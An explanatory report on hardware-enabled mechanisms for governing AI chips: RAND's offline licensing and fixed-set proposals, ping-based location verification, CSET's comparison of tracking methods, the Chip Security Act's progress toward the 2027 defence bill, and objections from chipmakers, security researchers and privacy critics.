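# RAND's hardware-enabled governance mechanisms and the debate over on-chip AI verification

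## The 2024 RAND paper and its two mechanisms

Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) are security features in an AI chip, or in the hardware around it, that report on or limit what the chip does. Much of the interest in them comes from a weakness in export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales abroad of the most advanced AI chips, but once a chip has shipped, the seller cannot see where it goes next or what its owner runs on it. In January 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, proposed building some of the controls into the chips themselves. They described chips that work at full speed only while an authority keeps renewing their permission, and chips that can exchange data quickly only with a fixed group of other chips. In return, the US might allow freer sales of such chips.

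### Export controls and the word "exempt"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, sorts goods into categories called Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs). ECCN 3A090 covers chips above set levels of performance, and ECCN 4A090 covers the computers and components that contain them. (The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would apply to the same two categories, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.)

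BIS introduced these controls in October 2022 to slow China's military modernisation and its surveillance programmes, and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revised rule set a presumption of denial for licences to export to China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and a presumption of approval for most others. But on 13 January 2026 BIS formalised the Trump administration's decision to permit exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology.

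In one of the 2023 rule's seven questions for the public, BIS invited technical solutions that would keep 3A090 and 4A090 items from working together in the large numbers needed to train a big AI model with dangerous capabilities. It wanted proposals that would be difficult to circumvent, with estimates of their cost, timeline and likely demand. BIS could then exempt items with a good enough built-in limit from the two categories. A chip exempted from 3A090 would fall outside it despite its performance, and its seller would no longer need a licence under that category.

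Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and Everett Smith wrote the RAND paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) with Lennart Heim, Prateek Puri, Michael J. D. Vermeer and Zev Winkelman. The 81-page working paper (DOI 10.7249/WRA3056-1) is almost certainly an answer to BIS's request for comments. Its subtitle begins *Developing Technical Solutions to Exempt Items* and then names the two categories, repeating the heading of BIS's question almost word for word. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records that BIS had extended its comment deadline to 17 January 2024, and RAND dates the paper 18 January.

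*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* is meant to introduce the concept of HEMs and show how they could serve US goals for governing AI. It first covers the export control objectives that HEMs could support, then the threats HEMs might face, the attack vectors that might compromise them, and the protections that could counter those attacks.

Ten days before the RAND paper, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published a similar proposal, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which called for a hardened security module on every high-performance data centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where required, an up-to-date operating licence.

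### Firmware, keys and attestation

Both of RAND's mechanisms use standard computer security techniques. Firmware is the low-level software stored on a device that runs its basic functions. Signing keys come in pairs. The holder signs messages with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and the message is unaltered. Personal computers and AI chips already use such signatures for secure boot, which lets a device start only if its firmware has a valid signature.

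In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement of which device it is and what software it runs, using a private key that its owner cannot read. A regulator or customer can check the statement remotely against the chip's public key. Ping-based location verification also uses signed replies, and times them to set an upper limit on the chip's distance from a server. Both methods depend on the private key staying inside the chip.

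### Offline licensing

Kulp later returned to both mechanisms in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written with a group made up mostly of university hardware security researchers. The paper grew out of a workshop in August 2024, and Kulp does not speak for RAND in it. It follows the RAND paper in dividing offline licensing into a licence, a meter and a throttle.

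The licence is a small digital file, unrelated to the licence an exporter needs from BIS. A licence provider, which could be a regulator, issues it for one chip and a set amount of computational work, gives it a serial number and signs it with a private key. The chip's owner then loads the file. The chip itself does not need to be online for any of this.

Before accepting the licence, the chip rules out counterfeits by checking the signature against the provider's public key, which is stored in memory the owner cannot modify. The chip also checks that the device number in the licence matches its own, so that one licence cannot be used on multiple chips. Finally, it rejects any licence with a lower serial number than the last one it used, so that old licences cannot be reused.

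From then on, the meter counts how much the chip is used. Kulp and colleagues were open to several measures of use. Their list, as quoted by O'Gara and colleagues, includes hours of running time, energy, arithmetic operations and the volume of data moved to memory. The choice matters because traffic between chips rises when many of them train or run one model together, whereas energy and clock cycles show only how hard the hardware is working. Modern AI chips already measure many of these quantities for debugging, but the user can reset the counters. A licensing meter would need a count that the user cannot change and that is kept when the power goes off.

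Once the chip has done the work its licence allows, the throttle shuts it down or reduces its speed until it receives another licence.

Some invented numbers, which are not RAND's, show the scale. Suppose a chip averages 4×10^14 operations per second and holds a licence for 3.1×10^21 operations:

3.1×10^21 ÷ 4×10^14 ≈ 7.8 million seconds ≈ 90 days

A smuggler who took the chip on the first day of a 90-day licence would get at most 90 days of full use out of it. Smaller licences would reduce that use but require more renewals. Even with 90-day licences, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need more than 1,100 new licences a day, and O'Gara and colleagues list checking licences at this scale as an unsolved problem.

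An allowance measured in operations also does not run down while the chip is idle, so an owner could stockpile licences to use after the regulator stops issuing them. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest adding a real-time clock so that licences also expire on a set date.

Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock functions of chips they already own, is a commercial precedent. The security researcher Rohlf (2024) compared the idea to digital rights management, which restricts copying of films and games.

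Under offline licensing, a smuggled chip becomes unusable only if the provider stops renewing its licence, which the provider will do only if it knows or suspects that the buyer no longer has the chip. A buyer who has secretly passed chips on could keep applying in its own name, and cryptography does not prevent this. Offline licensing is still a real improvement because somebody has to repeat the lie every few months, but it works much better alongside inspections or some check on where chips are.

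### The fixed set

The other mechanism, called a fixed set, lets each chip run at full speed but limits which other chips it can exchange data with quickly. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data over very fast links. In a fixed set, the manufacturer assembles a predetermined group of chips into a pod, where they can communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside.

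O'Gara and colleagues credit the RAND paper with the concept, though the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already outlined it in a question. Its example was a set of up to 256 AI chips that could not communicate beyond the set faster than 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device would prove its membership to the others with a cryptographic signature, using private keys stored in a tamperproof part of the chip. BIS hoped buyers could still train small and medium-sized models.

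To see what such a limit does, take the chip from the licensing example and put 256 of them in a set. These figures are again an illustration and not RAND's. Together the chips perform about 10^17 operations per second. A training run of 10^26 operations, the size above which a 2023 US executive order (since revoked) required developers to report to the government, would take them

10^26 ÷ (256 × 4×10^14) ≈ 9.8×10^8 seconds ≈ 31 years.

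To finish in 90 days, a developer would need around 32,000 chips, or about 126 sets working as one.

The slow outside link is there to prevent that. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so sending one full set of updates over a 1 gigabyte per second link takes over half an hour. Conventional training exchanges updates at every step, so the transfers alone would take about 230 days over ten thousand steps.

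The idea is fragile because the arithmetic assumes that training needs frequent, heavy communication, and researchers are steadily learning to train over slower and more distant connections. O'Gara and colleagues expect progress in decentralised training to weaken limits on cluster size more than it weakens licensing or location checks.

Maintenance is also a problem, because chips in large clusters fail often enough to matter to operators, and a set with permanent membership has no obvious way to admit replacements. O'Gara and colleagues therefore also discuss an adjustable cap, under which each chip checks the identity of its neighbours and connects to no more than an authorised number of them. A regulator could change that number later, but this brings back a remote control channel that somebody has to secure. A plain fixed set needs nothing further from the authorities after the sale.

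The two mechanisms also differ in what they limit after chips are diverted. A diverted fixed set keeps working indefinitely, but only at a scale that BIS was prepared to tolerate. Offline licensing should eventually stop or slow a diverted chip, but until then the licence does not limit the size of the cluster it can join.

### Attackers, protections and limits

How much protection either mechanism needs depends on who is trying to get round it. O'Gara and colleagues use three classes of attacker, which they take from the CNAS report:

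- Minimally adversarial attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery.
- Covertly adversarial attackers will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden.
- Openly adversarial attackers will spend very heavily and do not care who notices.

They grade protections in a similar way. A tamper-evident design lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that somebody has interfered with the chip. A tamper-resistant design puts interference beyond the budget of some attackers, and a tamper-respondent one reacts to interference, for instance by deleting keys. A tamper-proof design is one that no relevant attacker could defeat.

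Tamper evidence may be enough for a cloud company in a friendly country that expects inspectors and values its reputation. It achieves almost nothing against a government that no longer cares about being caught, and an exemption from export controls would matter most for that kind of customer.

Kulp and his later co-authors concede that it may be difficult to guarantee that hardware is completely tamper-proof. Engineers have not extensively tested existing protections on high-performance AI chips. Much of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and any sealed enclosure has to let that heat out. False alarms are another worry. If each chip raised one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day.

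HEMs also do nothing about chips that lack them, and manufacturers are turning those out in growing numbers. Nor can a licence or a connection limit of this kind distinguish a harmless training run from a dangerous one, since both mechanisms restrict only quantity. (Verifiable reports of what a training run contained would be a separate mechanism.)

The later paper is less optimistic about the exemption promised in RAND's subtitle. O'Gara and colleagues write that regulators might need extremely high confidence in HEMs before rolling back any export controls, and would probably still want other layers of defence. They find it more plausible that HEMs would keep the US from extending its controls to more countries, such as those through which smugglers route chips to China. That would benefit chipmakers less than an exemption, but it might be enough to interest one with customers in those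 countries.

### A version in firmware

The RAND paper surveyed the options without specifying a finished design. James Petrie, a researcher influenced by the RAND and CNAS authors, tried to find the simplest version of offline licensing that could work soon. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, published in April 2024, he concluded that a firmware update might be enough.

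In this design, the chip completes secure boot and then checks its memory for a valid, unused licence. If it finds none, it returns an error message and does no computation. If it finds one, it records the licence's serial number, adds the allowance to its meter and counts down as it works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. Owners could request licences by email or through a web portal, even for chips with no network connection. Petrie would leave licensing decisions to a regulator, because a chipmaker has a conflict of interest, but would let the chipmaker distribute the licence files.

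The meter counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations. Every AI chip can track them, and they are a close proxy for how long the chip has been in use. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 gigahertz would use up in about eight days.

The design assumes three features that Petrie describes as relatively common:

- firmware verification, so that the chip runs only firmware the manufacturer has signed;
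- rollback protection, so that the owner cannot go back to an older version without the licensing code;
- memory that keeps its contents without power and that an attacker cannot easily rewrite, to store the chip's identity and a record of used licences.

Nvidia's product documentation for the H100, a leading AI chip at the time, mentions firmware authentication and rollback protection. Petrie infers from this that the chip has secure memory, since rollback protection needs somewhere to store the minimum permitted firmware version. It is unclear how much of that memory is free, but Petrie guesses tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence permanently used one bit, a hundred bits would last a little over two years with the sample licence and almost 25 years with 90-day licences. A practical scheme would probably have to issue larger licences than the sample, which would let a missing chip keep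 working for longer.

Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a more robust version and a year to deployment, compared with two to four years for a design with new hardware. The update could in principle reach chips customers already have, but the owners would have to install it. Petrie suggested making installation a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases.

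Petrie acknowledges that firmware alone cannot stop physical attacks, but argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. That argument is plausible for a small smuggler but much less so for a state. All of these estimates come from public documents, without access to the chip's internal design, and Petrie calls the whole assessment a best guess. Two years later, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that engineers had still largely not examined the mechanisms in policy proposals.

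rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* already proposes that BIS attach conditions to chip exports, including tamper-resistant security mechanisms and regular compliance reports from exporters. It suggests a staged delay before compliance because some of the mechanisms may need years of research.

### Simple designs and the signing key

Security is an engineering reason to keep any of these mechanisms simple. O'Gara and colleagues observe that small, simple security components are less likely to contain hidden vulnerabilities, and that a monitoring system that needs access to more of the chip gives attackers more to target.

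Simplicity does less to prevent misuse by the authorities. Petrie's version of offline licensing needs little more than a counter and a signature check, but whoever holds the signing key can stop every licensed chip by refusing to renew its licence. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, perhaps two thirds of an approved group, so that one stolen key could not be used alone to forge licences. This rule would also prevent any single regulator from cutting off a chip owner, but a large enough minority could block renewals for everyone.

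## The case for verifying where chips are

Offline licensing works only if the provider learns that a chip has gone missing, and since 2024 much of the political effort has gone into the narrower problem of detecting missing chips. Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. It does not change the chip's speed or connections, so its supporters present it as a smaller demand than a licence or a limit on use. They argue that smugglers are moving large numbers of chips to China and that BIS has little ability to detect it.

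### The scale of smuggling

Few people still dispute that chips are being smuggled, though the quantity is much less certain. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The best current figure for chip smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Epoch estimated that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The number of physical chips is lower, about 466,000, because many were newer and faster models. Smuggled chips would account for roughly a third of China's total computing power at the central estimate,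 and most of it at the top of the range.

Epoch AI reached this figure by blending two estimates. For the first, it looked at how chips leave legitimate channels and added up public allegations worth about 282,000 H100s. It adjusted that total down for claims that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it looked at the Chinese market and multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely volume each one handles, which gave about 700,000.

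Epoch AI's estimate of chip diversion rests on mostly unproven public allegations and an assumed detection rate. Nearly nine tenths of the alleged diversion comes from two cases, one against employees of the server maker Supermicro and one concerning Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege the diversion of $2.5 billion in chips but explicitly trace only $510 million worth of servers to China. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, with a range of 10% to 80%, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

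Other estimates are similar, but they are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Researchers at CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that figure to the equivalent of 452,000 H100s over two years, and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model in its own market estimate. But even the low end of Epoch AI's range would fill almost three clusters of 100,000 H100s, which is enough to justify looking for a better way to find missing chips.

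### What BIS can see

American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but the chips are made in other countries and may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching their users. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained to Tavenner that each sale is an opportunity for diversion. BIS looks for diversion in trade and licensing records, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and occasional checks on buyers overseas. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips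 end up after their first export.

Restricted chips reach buyers by varied routes. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in the packaging of some server shipments, and sometimes in the servers themselves, according to a Reuters report relayed by Crouse (2025) in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*. This can work when investigators already suspect a shipment, but it is not a practical way to monitor hundreds of thousands of chips.

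Megaspeed illustrates the gap in chip tracking that supporters of location verification want to close. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, some or all of which may be in China. Regular location checks could have exposed the shortfall while it was still growing and identified the missing chips.

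Supporters also say such a check would reveal little. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit campaigning for a legal requirement, argues that the software would confirm a chip's approximate region without exposing the models it trains or the data it processes. Operators already record each chip's power use and temperature, which reveal more about a customer's activity than the check would.

That is a fair description of a location check alone, but some of its proponents have wanted to build on it, so it could become a step towards controls on how chips run. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggested that regulators might eventually lock or slow chips found in restricted places, once chips had mechanisms for doing so.

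### How a ping limits distance

Brass and Aarne proposed ping-based location verification, which needs a set of servers at known places, called landmarks. A single check has four steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip a freshly generated random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the reply.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
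4. The landmark converts the delay into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within about 200 km. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable, so the check rules out China. Radio and laser links through air or space are faster, at about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious regulator would use that speed and get a limit of 300 km, which still rules out China.

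Now suppose the reply takes 40 milliseconds. The chip could be up to 4,000 km away, a radius that includes Shenzhen, but it could also be across the street from the landmark, because internet routes are seldom straight and busy or badly configured networks add delay. A slow reply proves nothing by itself, but it is a reason to send an inspector or test the chip from another landmark.

The method is hard to fool because an owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer by sending a signal faster than light. Putting a relay computer in Singapore while the chip sits in Shenzhen would not help, because the relay would have to forward each challenge to the chip for signing, and the journey would again take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip cannot sign its answers in advance because the number in each challenge is random. The method fails if somebody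 copies the private key out of the chip and uses it to sign in Singapore.

Landmarks also have to be in the right places. A server in Hanoi, roughly 150 km from the Chinese border, could rule out a chip being in China only if the chip replied within about 1.5 milliseconds. AI Frontiers estimates that a worldwide system, which a firmware update could bring to existing chips, would need fewer than 500 landmarks. IAPS had estimated the early cost at under $1 million.

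Transformer reports that the method has also been demonstrated on Nvidia H100 chips, using landmark servers and signed replies. The H100 already has a private key for remote attestation, so the demonstration is good evidence that location checks can work without a new generation of hardware. It is much weaker evidence that they would be reliable across hundreds of thousands of chips on poor networks, or against an owner willing to take the hardware apart.

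### CSET's assessment

The most thorough public comparison of methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They judged each method by whether a regulator can verify the result, how accurate it is, how secure it is against cheating, and whether the regulator can repeat it.

They compared five categories of method:

- physical inspections, in which somebody visits the site;
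- inspections by mail;
- inspections by video;
- inventory management tools;
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, pings and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to.

Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the other methods fell short on security, and that some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it should detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Pings' advantage should grow as companies deploy more chips, because a landmark can check another thousand chips far more cheaply than a person can. CSET still calls the overall cost feasible but "non-trivial", which is more guarded than IAPS's early estimate.

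CSET recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. The combination makes sense because pings can screen a large number of chips but cannot show why a reply was slow, while an inspector can find the cause, but only at one site at a time. Chips in the same data centre usually share a network, so a single visit might explain thousands of slow replies.

A measured location also means little unless someone knows where the chip is supposed to be. CSET would make one body responsible for tracking and checking each chip's expected location, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. For the servers, CSET prefers a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer would be policing its own customers. Under CSET's proposal, companies could at first choose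 any method that met the four criteria, and BIS would decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one.

CSET expects location verification to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that it has "significant shortcomings" that limit its effectiveness and net value and have received too little attention. Some limits are built into the method. A chip that stops responding may be in China, or it may be broken, switched off or on a network without internet access. A chip that responds correctly from Malaysia may be rented over the internet to a Chinese customer, which US rules generally allow. Leads are also of little use to an agency without the staff to pursue them.

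Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling that location checks would deter "unknowable". Their benefit also depends on how much diversion existing enforcement misses. The checks would add fairly little if investigators already detect 80% of diversion, the top of Epoch AI's range, but could add much more if they detect only 10%.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House version, whose co-sponsors include Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist. Under the original text, exported chips would have needed a "chip security mechanism" within six months of the bill becoming law. CSIS lists export certificates, regular check-ins with a server and software authentication as possible forms. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of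 diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The required mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and it must allow reliable verification of whether somebody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It would have to do so "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment. The H100 demonstration has some legal importance under that last condition, because the demonstration supports the argument that pings already qualify.

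The committee's options include regular on-site audits, company attestations and pings, according to Rehman and to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). One of these would be enough. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises this as a measured approach that lets companies pick the method that suits them. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, reads the text as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department. The quoted wording fits that reading better, although the department could let companies choose.

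The choice of method matters because some are much weaker than others. A company's own attestation is reliable only if the company is honest, and verification is meant to catch buyers who aren't. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An owner with advance notice could fill empty racks with borrowed servers before the inspector arrived. A bill that allows all of these methods could therefore produce a strong system or a nearly useless one, depending on the rule Commerce writes.

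The Chip Security Act is also mandatory, unlike RAND's 2024 proposal. RAND would let a company decide whether an exemption from export controls was worth the engineering, whereas the bill requires location checks on chips in the same two export categories and leaves the controls in place. Chipmakers understandably prefer RAND's approach, and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposes the bill. But the bill can work with much weaker technology, because when a location check fails, BIS misses a smuggler it would probably have missed without the check. Under RAND's proposal, if the limit built into an exempted chip failed, the US would have given up its control over that chip and gained nothing in return.

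The Center for AI Safety adds that the bill cannot be read to require kill switches or geofencing, which disables a device outside a permitted area. A smuggled chip would therefore keep working at full speed after a failed check, until investigators found it or its supplier cut off further sales.

### Into the defence bill

By July 2026 lawmakers were trying to attach the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation and comparable chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

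Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval they needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, backs all three measures.

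On 4 December the final text was not yet out, but Bloomberg expected it within days. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that the bill still offers a choice of methods. If so, Congress may allow a method that CSET found insufficiently secure. Negotiators had already softened the MATCH Act's rules on servicing, so the text Congress votes on may also differ from the March wording of the Chip Security Act.

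The bill would then need President Trump's signature, and his administration's record is mixed. Its AI plan called for exploring location verification, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, confirmed in 2025 that officials were discussing both software and physical tracking, according to Tom's Hardware. But the White House also backed Nvidia's successful effort that year to keep another chip export measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defence bill. A veto would put at risk the whole defence package, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Trump has vetoed it once, in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

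## Objections from industry, security researchers and privacy critics

Chipmakers' first complaint about the Chip Security Act is that nobody has run the kind of system it would require at scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, published the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), in which chief executive John Neuffer refused to support blanket mandates for on-chip mechanisms that are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

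The H100 demonstration does not resolve this, because chips with honest owners will also miss checks, some because they are in "air-gapped" data centres, which operators deliberately keep off the internet. If 1% of a million legitimate chips missed a check in a given week, someone would have 10,000 false leads to clear, although many would come from the same few sites. In July 2025 the association and other trade bodies asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of feasibility and standards before any legislation, as Transformer reported.

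The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* calls the trade bodies' position a Catch-22, because they oppose deploying the technology and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against it. On air-gapped sites, it points out that the bill also accepts on-site audits and company attestations. The first reply is only partly right, since a voluntary trial could supply the missing evidence without a mandate. The second reply is sound for audits but weaker for attestations.

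Neuffer's statement also came about three weeks before the committee passed its looser version of the bill, and the text has changed further since. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (June 2026) offered a revised version for the House defence bill. It would require a company attesting to its chips to show that it keeps continuous, secure control of them, including during repair and disposal. It does not direct the Commerce Department to mandate any location check that needs physical changes to hardware. Negotiators may settle on different wording, but "on-chip mechanisms" are now one option among several.

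### What Nvidia has said and built

Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had privately accepted that the company could comply. Foster recalled them saying "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America, but said they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. The account therefore depends on Foster's memory, and he wants the bill to pass. It is believable mainly because of what Nvidia has publicly said and built.

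In May 2025 AI Frontiers reported that Nvidia had acknowledged it could feasibly develop a system for sending "limited telemetry", including a chip's location. The Center for AI Safety treats this as an admission that location verification is feasible. That slightly overstates what Nvidia acknowledged, because it is easier to collect data from a willing customer than to get reliable proof from an unwilling one.

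Nvidia then built software close to what it had described. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report from December 2025, said the company had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software used time delays and the chips' confidential computing features, which protect data during processing and let a chip prove what it is running. Nvidia announced the service that month as a tool for monitoring the health of a customer's chips. Customers choose whether to install it, and it can read data from the chips but cannot change how they run.

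The product, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available and free. Its dashboard can group enrolled chips by physical or cloud location. Fleet Intelligence also uses signed evidence from each chip to check daily that nobody has altered the firmware. Nvidia supports these checks on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

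Fleet Intelligence already has much of what a location check would need, including software on each server and a central service that receives regular reports. But a smuggler would not install it. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate a chip's country but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Reuters had earlier reported that Google tracks the location of its in-house AI chips for security, but this also relies on a cooperative owner, since Google has no reason to deceive itself. These examples make it hard to defend calling location checks "potentially infeasible", though "untested" is still fair when the owner wants to cheat.

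### Cost and lost customers

The official cost estimate is small, but it leaves out the most important item, the chip security mechanisms themselves. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the cost to BIS at $12 million through 2031, which would pay for about ten more employees. The office also expects companies to spend less than $214 million a year supplying information to the Commerce Department. Advanced chips already need export licences, so the office does not count new licence conditions, including the security mechanisms, as a mandate.

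The equipment looks cheap, at least for pings. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The Center for AI Safety values the 140,000 chips that smugglers may have moved in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion, or about $36,000 to $50,000 each. At those prices, the largest network would cost about as much per year as 250 to 350 smuggled chips. Staff, customer support and follow-up inspections would add to that, and CSET's more cautious view of the overall cost is probably safer.

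The objection about delay was stronger against the original bill, which allowed 180 days although a major change to a chip's architecture typically takes two or three years. Huizenga's June text gives Commerce 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them. Rehman objects that the deadlines are now far too long, given how fast AI is moving.

Lost sales are a more serious worry, because they depend on what foreign buyers believe about the chips. A customer who wrongly believes that a harmless location check is a threat might buy from Huawei instead. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but objects to a government mandate, which it says would suggest growing American control over the technology and make buyers doubt its security and privacy. CSIS has also asked whether such controls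 would preserve or erode global trust in American technology.

Supporters answer that the alternatives would also reduce sales, because if the US cannot tell where chips go, it has to restrict whole regions where smuggling is likely, and buyers there will turn to Chinese suppliers anyway. Six companies have backed the bill as good for business, according to an NBC News report, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. One of them, GeoComply, sells location verification and stands to gain from the bill.

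Huizenga's text offers chipmakers a little on this point. Commerce would have to send Congress any recommendations it has for loosening export controls on chips with security mechanisms. This resembles RAND's bargain, but the text doesn't guarantee that controls would be loosened. Commerce could also waive the requirements, though the waiver would be difficult to use even if the department wanted to help chipmakers. It would have to find that the requirements unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export control powers were inadequate to deal with competing foreign chips.

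Any estimate of how many customers would leave is a guess, because no buyer has yet had to choose between a chip with a mandatory location check and a Chinese chip without one. Transformer judged in 2025 that Chinese competitors were still far behind in quality and scale. This limits the immediate risk, but the risk grows as Huawei improves.

### An attacker who owns the chip

Chris Rohlf (2024) published the best-known security critique of HEMs three months after the RAND and CNAS papers. It concerns licences and limits on use, so not all of it applies to location checks.

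Most computer security keeps attackers away from the device, but a hostile government could buy large numbers of chips with a HEM and study them for as long as it liked. Rohlf expects such a government to spend far more on defeating a HEM than anyone spends on breaking into an iPhone, because the reward is access to restricted computing power. It would also target the designers' source code and the engineers who wrote it. Rohlf concludes that a HEM would have to be nearly perfect to have long-term value.

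A governance mechanism can be built into a chip's hardware or its firmware, and both options seem to have drawbacks. Hardware protections are harder to defeat, but they raise the cost of each chip, are difficult to change later and may take up space that could hold more processing cores. Firmware is cheaper and more flexible, but it tends to contain the same kinds of flaws as other software. Patching, the usual remedy, works less well when the device belongs to an adversary, who has no reason to install the patch.

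Rohlf's most useful contribution is a standard for judging designs: the cost of an attack should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips attacked. If an attacker spends a fixed sum *F* on research and then *c* on each of *N* chips, then:

average cost per chip = *F* ÷ *N* + *c*

If the research to find one general flaw cost $50 million, an invented figure, a state that used the flaw on 500,000 chips would pay $100 per chip, which is trivial compared with a chip price of $36,000 or more. If each chip also needed $5,000 of separate work, the state's total would rise from $50 million to $2.55 billion. A smuggler with only 1,000 chips would pay $50,000 per chip for the research alone, which would roughly double the price even if the flaw were general.

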